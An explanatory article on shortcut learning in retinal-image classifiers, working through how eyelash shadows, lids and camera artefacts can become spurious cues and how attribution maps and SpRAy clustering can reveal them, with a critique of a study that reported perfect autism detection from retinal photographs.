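A neural network's output depends on its weights, which are millions of numbers that start out random or come from an earlier task. During training, software runs photographs through the network in small batches, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The software has no information about which parts of a photograph are retina and which are eyelash. If an eyelash's shadow helps predict the labels, training will adjust the weights so that the output depends on the shadow.

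### What the shadow is worth

Most classifiers use cross-entropy to measure error, which *Learning from few examples* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2022) explains as the level of "surprise" at the true label. If the network gives a probability p that an eye is diseased, the error is −ln p when the eye is diseased and −ln(1 − p) when it is healthy. For a healthy eye, an output of 0.60 gives an error of 0.92, and an output of 0.99 gives an error of 4.6.

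In clinic A, a shadow appears in 150 of 500 diseased photographs and 50 of 500 healthy ones. A network that has learned nothing might output 0.50 every time, for an average error of ln 2 = 0.693. If it learns only the shadow, its best outputs are 0.75 for photographs with a shadow and 0.44 for those without, and the average error falls to 0.661. Training will still make this small improvement, because the network's initial outputs for the 200 shadowed photographs add up to 100 expected cases, while 150 of those photographs are labelled diseased. Each adjustment therefore raises the weight on the shadow until the two totals agree.

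The shadow can also help a network that already detects some disease in the retina. Probabilities are easiest to combine as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Assume that the shadow is independent of the retinal evidence among diseased eyes, and also among healthy ones. Then Bayes' rule gives:

log-odds with the shadow = log-odds from the retina + ln(0.30/0.10)

The last term is ln 3 = 1.10. Suppose the chance of disease based on the retina alone is 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds. A shadow raises the log-odds to 0.25, or a 56% chance, which is above a 50% threshold for referral. Without a shadow, the term is ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25, which lowers the chance to 25%.

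In clinic A, these are the correct probabilities. Of 1,000 patients with a 30% chance of disease, 300 are ill. A shadow appears in the images of 90 ill patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones. Referring everyone with a shadow finds 90 cases, misses 210 and raises 70 false alarms, for a total of 280 errors, compared with 300 if no one is referred. In clinic B, where the shadow rates are reversed, the same rule finds 30 cases, misses 270 and raises 210 false alarms, for a total of 480 errors. A patient with a shadow there has a 12.5% chance of disease, but the classifier still gives 56%.

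The shadow leads to a referral only when the retinal evidence puts the chance of disease between 25% and 50%. A patient at 95% moves to 98% and would be referred either way. The harm in a new clinic would therefore fall mostly on borderline patients, and a test set full of obvious cases might not reveal it. The figure of 1.10 depends on the independence assumption. If older patients in each group have both more shadows and more visible damage, the retinal evidence already contains some of the information the shadow provides, and the correct increase is smaller.

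*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* shows the same effect in photoacoustic imaging, which uses light to produce sound waves in tissue. The study varied the correlation between the scanner and peripheral artery disease, measured by the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. A classifier trained on data with a phi of −0.5 did well only on test sets that kept or strengthened that correlation, while one trained without the correlation performed consistently on all the test sets. For comparison, the eyelash shadow in clinic A has a phi of 0.25.

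### Why a shadow can be easier to learn than a lesion

The shadow would add no information if the retina were enough to classify every image, but in practice a network may learn the shadow first, which leaves less error to drive the learning of lesions. *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening* (2026) similarly argues that training on labels alone does nothing to make a network use vessel width when an easier cue is available.

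*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which it calls availability. Its theory and experiments show that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. In theory, some bias of this kind is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut also becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises. A large imbalance between patient groups would then make an artefact both more useful for predicting the label and faster to learn.

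Size probably makes many artefacts more available than the earliest signs of diabetic retinopathy. These are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the smallest vessels that look like red dots. *Geometric Self-Supervised Learning*, which describes a program for finding lesions, sets the upper limit for a microaneurysm at 1/200th of the size of the image. If "size" means width, that is 1.1 pixels in a photograph reduced to 224 pixels across. (If it meant area, the spot could be 18 pixels across, or about a millimetre of retina in a 45-degree photograph, which is far too large.)

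Nobody seems to have published the width of an eyelash shadow in a 45-degree photograph, so an exact comparison isn't possible. However, *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a study of methods for explaining classifiers, simulated blinks that hid 1% to 3% of the retina's width, or about 2 to 7 pixels at this scale. Under BRSET's 80% rule, a shadow at the edge could cover almost 7,900 of the 39,400 pixels in the round field.

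Shrinking the photograph also fades small details more than large ones, because each new pixel averages the area it replaces. A dark spot half a pixel wide keeps about a fifth of its contrast, a line half a pixel wide keeps about half, and a broad shadow keeps nearly all of it. Even a thin lash therefore keeps more contrast than a dot of the same width, and it appears in many more pixels.

Larger inputs help less with ultra-widefield images because each image covers 200 degrees. At 512 pixels across, each pixel covers roughly 0.4 degrees, twice as much as in a 45-degree photograph at 224 pixels. A microaneurysm at the size limit would be about 0.6 pixels wide, unless the researchers cropped the image first.

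Networks can also learn to recognize eyelids from few examples, as Feng and colleagues showed for upper lids with a collection of 243 images. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, Xiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline lids and fingers using 300 ultra-widefield images, and found that even fewer were enough to be useful. Their lesion classifier used 3,789 images, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because an outline gives more information per image than a diagnosis does.

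### What a classifier can inherit

Few research groups train a retinal classifier from random weights. Berk and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and adjusted all its weights. Others start from a retinal foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled retinal images and adapted to particular tasks. RETFound is the best-known example.

Pretraining without labels shapes a network's representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image, but cannot teach the network that a shadow means disease. A classifier built on this network may be just one extra layer that weighs those numbers. If the numbers describe shadows clearly and small lesions poorly, every classifier that uses them starts with the same disadvantage. Each clinic's labels then determine whether a shadow counts for or against disease, so classifiers trained at clinics A and B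 could learn opposite shortcuts from the same pretrained model.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays had inherited a shortcut from PubMedCLIP, the pretrained medical model they built it on. They used 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from one archive and 535 X-rays from a second collection, which included images with and without COVID-19. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the archive correctly, but raised false alarms for 40% of the COVID-negative images in the second collection. Kauffmann and colleagues traced the problem to PubMedCLIP, which represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had writing on them.

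The effect also appeared in general-purpose models. A classifier built on CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, distinguished types of truck with 85.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 80.5% when Kauffmann and colleagues put the same kind of logo on every picture, so that the logo no longer helped identify the type of truck. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, represented the people in photographs of fish better than the fish. Both learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for a match.

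Methods that learn by matching two crops of one photograph could also learn shortcuts from retinal images, because the crops share the photograph's colour, grain and compression. Methods that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image have a different weakness, because an error over a shadow of thousands of pixels adds far more to the training loss than an error over a one-pixel microaneurysm. Both risks are inferred from how the methods work, as Kauffmann and colleagues did not test retinal models. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) found that RETFound's accuracy falls when the colour, contrast or brightness of the background is standardised, although the background also contains signs of disease.

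Another experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues suggests how a model could come to depend on noise. A model that detected factory defects relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths that detail away, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A retinal classifier that relied on sensor grain could fail in the same way after a clinic bought a better camera.

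### Lashes that look like lesions

An artefact can mislead a classifier without being a shortcut. For example, the classifier may mistake a dark lash for a haemorrhage, a patch of bleeding. This error makes it less accurate in the clinic where it was trained, so ordinary testing can reveal the problem, and training on more photographs of healthy eyes with lashes should help to correct it. The same test would not expose a shortcut, which improves accuracy in that clinic and would therefore raise the classifier's score.

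A network can also confuse lashes with bleeding early in training. Healthy photographs with lashes normally correct this, but clinic A has few of them. Most of its photographs with lashes come with a diagnosis of disease, so training may leave the confusion in place.

The best-described errors come from Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality transfer learning with knowledge infusion for diabetic retinopathy grading*. Their network grades ultra-widefield images on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to proliferative disease. It graded one healthy eye as having severe retinopathy, one step below proliferative, although Chen and colleagues had used other software to remove lids and lashes and trimmed the edges of the images. The network apparently mistook the place where the lashes meet the lid for a lesion, and may also have misread the optic disc as a deposit or a large haemorrhage.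 In other examples it ignored the lashes and graded the disease correctly.

The network may have responded to lashes simply because they resemble lesions. It uses maps of suspected lesions to help it grade, and at least one of those maps marked the border between lashes and retina as a dark lesion. The main version also learned to grade from 8,000 ordinary photographs and had no labels for ultra-widefield images, so it could not have learned from labels that lashes in those images go with severe disease.

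Lashes may also have been more common in some grades than in others, which would be more worrying. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with ultra-widefield labels, and that version could have learned such a difference. Most of the errors involving artefacts occurred in eyes with no retinopathy or only mild disease, where the retina shows few or no signs of disease to outweigh a misleading cue. Chen and colleagues did not report how often lashes appeared in each grade, so we can only suspect a shortcut.

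*Geometric Self-Supervised Learning* describes a program that marked eyelashes as bleeding spots, and stains on the lens as exudates, the pale deposits left by leaking vessels. Resemblance is the only plausible explanation for these errors, because the program never used patients' diagnoses. It learned from examples that a set of rules had picked out because they were darker or lighter than their surroundings. People make similar mistakes. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, non-physician graders, ophthalmologists and software all wrongly reported retinopathy that needed referral in the same two of 300 photographs. The paper attributes the human errors to microaneurysms combined with artefacts.

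Only two other studies seem to link lids or lashes to the output of a retinal network. In *Deep learning for detecting retinal detachment and discerning macular status*, one of the network's five false alarms was a normal eye whose ultra-widefield image included the inner surface of the lower lid. One image is not enough to determine whether the lid simply looked like a detachment or the network had learned to use lids as a shortcut.

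Xiao and colleagues provide the other example, which is the strongest hint of a wider problem. Heatmaps for their lesion classifier highlighted mainly the eyelids until the researchers masked lids and other artefacts with black pixels. With this masking, the average AUROC over five kinds of lesion rose from 0.91 to 0.97 at one outside hospital and from 0.84 to 0.95 at another. Masking cannot reveal the retina behind a lid, so if the comparison is sound, the lids themselves must have been interfering with the classifier.

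The comparison may not be sound, though. The percentages reported for the first hospital fit 159 images for every lesion without masking, but only 43 to 93 images for four of the five lesions with masking. For haemorrhages, the fifth lesion, the percentages fit 159 images in both cases, and the AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.961 with masking. This rise suggests that lids interfered with the classifier, but it does not show that they predicted the label in the training data, because Xiao and colleagues did not report how often lids appeared with and without each lesion.

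None of these four studies, all of ultra-widefield images, demonstrates that a classifier used a lid or lash because it predicted the diagnosis. No study seems to have shown a retinal classifier using a blink or sensor noise as a cue. *ConceptSMILE* added artificial blinks to a single photograph, but it did so to test whether explanations of the output remained reliable.

Studies with larger error counts rarely identify the type of artefact. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, an ophthalmologist reported image artefacts in 22 of 161 false alarms (13.7%) and natural light reflexes in another 17. The count doesn't show how many artefacts were lids or lashes, or how common artefacts were among patients whom the software correctly cleared. However, *Detection of multiple retinal diseases in ultra-widefield fundus images using deep learning*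 (2022) reports that its network generally focused on diseased areas despite distractions, and shows it detecting glaucoma from the optic disc in an image with a prominent reflection.

### A sex classifier that works on ungradable photographs

Networks can also tell men from women from retinal photographs, which eye specialists cannot readily do. A group of clinicians trained a classifier to do this on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs, using a Google service that requires no programming. It was right for 86.5% of gradable photographs outside its training set. On 714 photographs that two retina specialists had agreed were ungradable, it was right for 77.0%. Always answering "female" would have been right for roughly 56% of these, if they had the same share of women as the rest.

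The innocent explanation is that the classifier uses large structures that remain visible in a poor photograph. The specialists judged about 36% of the photographs not sharp enough to rule out details as small as microaneurysms, but many of those probably still showed the optic disc. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that the disc matters a good deal. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on single photographs of Singaporean adults, but only 0.69 on 649 photographs without the disc.

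The worrying explanation is that the classifier used differences in blur, darkness or lashes to tell men from women. Warwick and colleagues found that UK Biobank participants with an ungradable image were more likely to be male, so a network could learn to treat a poor photograph as a sign of a man. That simple rule would have made the classifier better at recognising men in the ungradable photographs, but its accuracy for men fell from 83.6% to 71.2%, compared with a fall from 88.8% to 82.6% for women. The classifier may still have used a subtler cue, such as the shape of a lid.

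The clinicians also tested the classifier on 252 gradable photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where its accuracy was 78.6%. It was right for 85.4% of eyes without disease at the fovea and 69.4% of eyes with it. The 85.4% is close to the original 86.5%, which is evidence against the classifier relying on a cue found only in UK Biobank. The classifier could still be using lids or lashes, because any difference in them between men and women would probably be much the same at Moorfields.

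Results from Berk and colleagues' much smaller sex classifiers weakly suggest that poor photographs can supply a cue that works only within one collection. Six networks trained on a public collection of 3,098 photographs of normal eyes had a median AUROC of 0.62 on held-out photographs from that collection and 0.59 on photographs from Vancouver. An ophthalmologist then removed 521 poor photographs from the public collection. Six new networks trained on the rest scored slightly lower on that collection, at 0.59, but slightly higher on the Vancouver photographs, at 0.61. A shortcut in the discarded photographs would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the two sets of Vancouver scores overlap almost completely.

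## Looking for artefacts with attribution maps

An attribution map is a heatmap that estimates how much each part of a photograph contributed to a classifier's output. If a network trained at clinic A relies on eyelash shadows, its maps should show a warm band where the shadows fall, as the heatmaps of Xiao and colleagues highlighted eyelids. Maps are much worse at revealing noise and colour casts, which spread over the whole frame.

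### How the maps work

The simplest map uses the gradient. Let S be the network's score for disease, in log-odds, and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The map gives each pixel the value

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training already requires derivatives of this kind for the weights, so a map takes only one more pass backwards through the network.

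A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose part of the network responds to a dark band, and its response reaches a maximum once the band is dark enough. Slightly lightening a very dark shadow then changes nothing, so the gradient inside the shadow is zero, even if the shadow has added 1.10 to the log-odds, as it would in clinic A. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of pictures running from a blank one to the real photograph, so it includes the change in score that occurs before the response levels off.

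Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a photograph into a stack of small grids called channels, each recording where some pattern occurs. In ResNet-50, the network that Feng and colleagues used, a photograph 224 pixels across ends up as 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM gives each channel k a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the strength of channel k in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells, 49 in this case. The map is the weighted sum of the channels:

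L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence for the chosen label remains. The software then enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph.

For example, suppose a channel for bleeding has a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 in one cell, giving that cell a value of 2.0. A channel for lashes has a weight of 0.2 and a strength of 3 in all seven cells of the bottom row, giving each a value of 0.6. The bleeding looks more than three times as important as any one cell of lashes. But ResNet-50 averages each of its last channels over all the cells before weighting them, so the cell values add up to the score, apart from a constant. The lashes therefore contribute more in total than the bleeding, 4.2 compared with 2.0.

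Relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score and divides it among the inputs one layer at a time. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes it back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In this formula, aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 2 and 1. Under the basic rule, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score. Practical versions add small terms to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, which makes the total approximate. A researcher can still add up the relevance along the lower edge of a photograph to estimate how much of the score came from there.

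Occlusion needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The software covers a patch P with grey, runs the photograph through the network again and records the fall in the score, S(x) − S(x with P covered). It then moves the patch and repeats. With a patch 16 pixels wide, moving 8 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel photograph takes 27 × 27 = 729 runs. Occlusion measures a real change in the output, but the grey square is itself an artefact that was absent from the training images, so some of the change may be due to the square rather than to the loss of what it covers.

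Some networks produce the map as part of their calculation. They score each small patch of the photograph without using the rest of it, then add up the evidence:

S = b + Σₚ sₚ

The decision depends only on the patch scores sₚ and the constant b, so a map of the scores shows each patch's contribution without estimating it. However, such a network cannot use relations between distant parts of the retina, such as how far a lesion lies from the macula.

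### What an eyelash or a noisy sensor leaves on a map

The upper lashes usually spoil the lower part of the picture, so a network that relied on them would tend to produce a warm-coloured band near the lower edge of the attribution maps for shadowed photographs. The band could be hard to see. If a shadow covers 7,900 pixels, the most that BRSET's 80% rule would allow, and adds 1.10 to the log-odds, spread evenly, each pixel gets 0.00014. If a microaneurysm one pixel wide adds the same 1.10, that pixel gets all of it. On a colour scale that runs from zero to the brightest pixel, the lesion is bright and the shadow is hard to tell from the background.

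Grad-CAM blurs the band instead, because each of its cells spans 32 pixels of the photograph, several times the width of the simulated blinks in *ConceptSMILE*. The map would show a warm patch at the lower edge, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the cause was a lash, a lid, a bright crescent or a lesion underneath.

Half of the shortcut does not appear in the map for disease. In clinic A, the absence of a shadow lowers the log-odds by 0.25, but the photograph then contains no object to highlight. In clinic B, the shadow counts as a sign of health, so the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes it from the map for disease. It would appear only in a separate map for the label "healthy".

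Even a clear band along the lashes in an attribution map does not establish a shortcut, because a network that misidentified lashes as bleeding, as Chen and colleagues' network may have done, would produce the same map.

With noise, the mathematics explains why the map fails. Take a network whose score depends on the strength of the grain, measured as the variance V of n pixels around their mean m:

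V = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)², so ∂V/∂xᵢ = 2(xᵢ − m)/n

If a classifier's score depends on the variance of the pixel values, the gradient at each pixel is proportional to that pixel's deviation from the mean. The map is then a faint copy of the grain, which is hard to notice because gradient maps tend to look grainy anyway. A colour cast is even harder to see. If the score depends on the average redness of the picture, the gradient is the same at every pixel and the map is a uniform grey.

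Occlusion does no better, because covering one forty-ninth of the photograph leaves almost all the grain visible. The effect of grain is easier to detect in a network that scores patches separately. If each of 49 patches adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the total is 4.9, or a 99% chance of disease, and the map shows a small positive score even on blank stretches of retina. A reader would miss this by looking only for hot spots instead of plotting all the patch scores.

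Real networks do not measure variance or average colour this neatly. They are likely to pick up a camera effect where it is strongest, such as noise in the dark parts of the frame or sharpening along the vessels and the rim of the optic disc. The map would then highlight anatomy, and readers could easily mistake the camera effect for an anatomical finding.

### Sorting many maps at once

Researchers usually inspect maps one photograph at a time, and a shortcut that affects few photographs can escape them. If a classifier relies on lashes in 5% of its decisions, the chance that ten randomly chosen maps include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point, that individual heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids such behaviour. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to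 do arithmetic but was responding to the people watching him.)

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy sorts relevance maps into groups for a person to inspect. The software first computes a map for every photograph in a chosen set, such as all those labelled diseased. It can then add up the relevance within each square of a coarser grid, which keeps the rough location and ignores small shifts. This helps a lot with a wide, faint shadow, because thousands of tiny values become a few large ones.

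Next, the software measures how alike each pair of maps is. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two maps written as lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. Identical maps score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The maps form a network in which each map is a point and each similarity is the strength of the link between two points.

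The software separates the maps into groups where the similarities between them are weak. In the basic version, it builds a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − W, where W holds the similarities between different maps and D holds each map's total similarity to the others. Suppose two maps highlight the lashes and two highlight a lesion, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Each map's total is then 1.1, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.4, 2.0 and 2.0. The two small eigenvalues indicate two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.4, (1, 1, −1, −1), is positive for the lash maps and negative for the lesion maps. With hundreds of maps, the software uses several eigenvectors as coordinates and looks for clusters among the resulting points.

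Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the analysis to a network playing two Atari games, *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. Distinct phases of play were more apparent when they analysed the relevance maps than when they analysed the game frames. Similarly, photographs with lashes might not stand out among retinal photographs, which also differ in colour, pigment and disease, but their relevance maps could stand out if the network relied on the lashes.

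Someone still has to look at every cluster, and a large collection can have many. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates part of this by scoring how cleanly the clusters in each class separate, so that researchers can inspect the classes with high scores first. It uses measures such as Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them. A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because clusters can also separate cleanly for harmless reasons. For example, left and right eyes are mirror images in retinal photographs, so maps that highlight the optic disc would form two very clean clusters unless the researchers flipped one side first.

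This method should work well for lashes because they fall in roughly the same place in every photograph. Lesions are scattered, so the lash maps should form the tighter group. In clinic A, up to 150 of the 500 diseased photographs could be in that group.

A shortcut that the network uses for every photograph is much harder to find this way. The reproducibility study illustrates SpRAy with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. A network could recognise the red zeros by colour but would need the shape for the rest, so the analysis has two strategies to separate. If all the zeros had been red, there might have been only one strategy and one cluster. The same would apply to a retinal collection in which one camera took all the photographs of diseased eyes.

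### How much to trust a map

An ophthalmologist can rate a map by how well its highlighted areas match the lesions a specialist would point to. This is a sensible test of whether the map would help a doctor, but a weak test for shortcuts, because the rating depends on both what the classifier uses and how well the method maps it. A classifier that reads the retina correctly gets a poor rating if the mapping method is bad, while one that uses a camera effect gets a good rating if the effect is strongest at a vessel or a lesion.

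The first of these problems does occur. Wang and colleagues found that the heatmap from an ordinary quality classifier located the bad regions of photographs poorly.

One check for the second problem is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the edges and contrast of the photograph, not anything the network learned. This check is especially useful for retinal images because the disc and vessels have the strongest edges in a healthy eye, so a method that only traces edges will produce maps that look anatomically sensible for any classifier, even an untrained one.

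Another check is to train the same network several times from different random starts. If the copies give the same diagnoses but different maps, no single map deserves much weight. Researchers can also alter the photograph slightly and see whether the explanation holds, as *ConceptSMILE* did with simulated blinks. All these checks test how well the map reflects the network's behaviour. A map that passes them all can correctly show that the network uses the disc without showing whether it uses the disc's anatomy or the way a camera renders it.

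### Autism and the optic disc

That gap matters for a study from Severance Hospital in Seoul, *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2023). It reported an AUROC of 1.00 for networks trained to distinguish autistic children and adolescents from others by their retinal photographs. The collection held 1,890 photographs of 958 participants, half of them autistic. An earlier and much smaller study, *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), had reported a sensitivity of 0.96 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.00) and a specificity of 0.91.

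Both groups in Seoul had a mean age of 7.8 years and were 82% male, so age cannot have served as a shortcut as it could in a study of diabetes. Kim and colleagues also excluded people with eye diseases that might affect the retina. But the hospital's department of child and adolescent psychiatry recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022, while the photographs of the others came from the ophthalmology department's archive and dated from December 2007 to February 2023.

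Most photographs in the comparison group carried panels along the top and bottom showing age, sex and examination date, which is direct evidence that the files differed. Kim and colleagues therefore cropped away the top and bottom 10%. That would remove the text, but not any difference in colour, sharpening or compression between the software that added the panels and the software that did not. Kim and colleagues name no camera in the article and describe the imaging environment in a supplement.

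After cropping, Kim and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 pixels across and trained ensembles of five ResNeXt-50 networks. They set aside 15% of the participants for testing, keeping both eyes of each participant in the same set, and repeated the process to obtain ten models. Mean sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all 1.00. Performance was the same with other split sizes and when they trained only on four-year-olds.

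The reported confidence interval, 1.00 to 1.00, makes this result look even more certain than it is. Kim and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling their results, and resampling a test set without errors can only produce more sets without errors. A test set held about 144 participants, and no errors among 144 would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. That figure applies only to photographs collected in the same way.

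To find out which parts of the photographs the networks used, Kim and colleagues applied Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. For each channel, the software dims the photograph except where the channel is active, runs the result through the network and uses the score to set the channel's weight. They averaged the maps of the five networks, and the averages highlighted the area of the optic disc. They then blacked out each photograph in steps of 5%, starting with the least important parts. The AUROC did not fall notably even with 95% removed, and they emphasise that it was still 1.00 with only the 10% of the image that contained the disc.

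Kim and colleagues conclude that the disc area is crucial for distinguishing autism. They point to earlier studies that found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in the retinas of autistic people, and to a correlation between the layer's thickness and the size of the disc. They also cite differences in the visual parts of the brain, and changes in the retinas of mice with mutations in genes linked to autism. A retinal sign of autism is therefore biologically plausible.

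But a perfect score requires much more than a difference in averages. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the AUROC to round to 1.00, d must be at least 3.6, so the groups hardly overlap. A network can combine several measurements, in which case only the combination has to reach 3.6. The combination would also have to match a diagnosis that clinicians make from behaviour, and if the test correctly detected autism in an undiagnosed child in the comparison group, that would count as an error.

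The erasing experiment cannot show whether the information in the disc area comes from the eye or the camera. The remaining 10% is about 5,000 pixels. In a 45-degree photograph of this size, the disc would be roughly 30 pixels across and cover about 700 pixels, so the patch would also include a lot of surrounding retina and vessels. The same lens, sensor and software produced every pixel in the patch and the rest of the frame.

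A network might need only a small part of the picture to tell two cameras apart by their sensor noise. Suppose the grain is 5% stronger in one camera than in the other. An estimate of its strength from n independent pixels has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 1% for 5,000 pixels. The gap between the cameras is five times this error, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√2), or 0.9998. With half as many pixels it is still 0.99. The texture of the retina would make the real task harder, and shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels to 224 could average away nearly nine-tenths of the grain. Colour and sharpening are therefore more likely cues than noise in this study, and a small patch also contains them.

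The disc may even be the best place to detect a camera's effects on an image. It is pale, so a shift in colour balance should be easy to see there. It is also bright enough to overexpose first, and the sharp edges of its rim and vessels show how strongly the software sharpens. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a network that relied on camera effects might produce a map centred on the disc. The map is also coarse, because at this image size the last layer of a ResNeXt-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, as in ResNet-50, and one cell is about as wide as the disc.

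The order of erasing also matters, because Score-CAM picks out the regions that support the network's answer, and keeping them tends to preserve that answer whatever it is based on. The article doesn't report a more informative comparison, which would be to keep a patch of the same size well away from the disc. If the AUROC stayed near 1.00 there too, the disc could hardly be the source of the signal.

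Results within the autistic group are the closest thing to a control, because the hospital recruited all of these participants in the same seven months, so differences between the two archives could not help the networks. Kim and colleagues trained networks to separate severe autism from mild or moderate autism. When severity was defined by the score from a standard observation by a trained professional, the AUROC was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.80). When it was defined by a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in, the AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The erasing experiment also gave a different result here, as the networks needed 70% of the image to reach an AUROC of even 0.70 for the professional's score.

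A camera shortcut would produce this pattern, but severity is also harder to predict. The average severity score was 7.0 and the cut-off was 8, so many participants on opposite sides of the cut-off differed by only a point or two. The networks for the professional's score also had only 305 photographs. Sample size is probably not the main reason for the pattern, though, because the networks still separated four-year-olds with and without autism, and four-year-olds must have been a small part of the collection.

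Kim and colleagues regard using a single hospital as a control for differences in how photographs are taken. It would be a good control if the hospital had photographed both groups with the same equipment over the same period, but an archive that spans fifteen years is unlikely to come from one camera with unchanged software.

The best argument against a shortcut based on date alone is that the periods overlap. If the 479 comparison participants were spread evenly over the fifteen years, about 18 would have been photographed in the months when the hospital recruited the autistic group. A network that recognised only the period could not separate those 18 from the autistic participants, so its AUROC would be about 0.98. To reach 1.00, it would need something else that distinguished the groups in 2022, such as a different room, camera or way of exporting files. The text panels make a difference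 in exporting plausible, although only "most" of the comparison photographs had them. If the archive contains children photographed on the same camera, in the same months and with the same export settings as the autistic group, the networks' scores for those children would be far more informative than the map.

Kim and colleagues also tested how confident the networks were on unfamiliar photographs. They used 962 images of diseased eyes from a public collection and measured the entropy of the output, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for an even split. Mean entropy was 0.01 on their own test photographs and 0.8 on the public ones; an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 24% or 76%. They take this as a sign that the ensemble can detect images it is not equipped to classify, but one would equally expect this result if the networks depended on the look of one hospital's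 files.

The public collection also had 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which Kim and colleagues left out because their own data already included people without autism. Those photographs would have made a small but useful test. Networks that had learned a retinal sign of autism should have classified most of them as not autistic, whereas networks that had learned differences in appearance between the two archives might have produced almost any result.

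The article's calibration scores, its other evidence of reliability, add no information beyond its accuracy figures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. In all four sets of severity results, it equals one minus the accuracy (for example, 0.34 when accuracy was 0.66). This would be expected if the scores were calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, in which case the score of 0 for autism only means that there were no errors, which the accuracy already showed.

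There is therefore strong reason to suspect that the networks in the Seoul study used a shortcut, but nobody has shown which property of the photographs they used. The design makes a camera effect possible, and the perfect score and weak severity results make it likely, but the map of the disc does not show whether the networks relied on one.

*retinal fundus imaging as biomarker for adhd* (2025) has a similar design but a different kind of classifier. Two South Korean hospitals recruited 323 children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder between April and October 2022, and the researchers again collected the comparison group retrospectively. A program called AutoMorph extracted numerical features of the retina from the photographs, and four types of model used only those features, with AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.969.

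This keeps raw grain and colour away from the classifier, and it allowed the researchers to use Shapley values, which divide the output among named measurements instead of pixels. Image quality can still affect those measurements. If a photograph is blurred or heavily compressed, the program may miss the thinnest vessels, and the Shapley values would then attribute the difference to the vessels. The results within the patient group were better than in the autism study, with an AUROC above 0.85 for deficits in visual attention, but performance was poor for auditory attention. Differences between old and new photographs cannot easily explain the visual result, although a difference between the two hospitals could.

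## Looking for artefacts by decomposing images and learned representations

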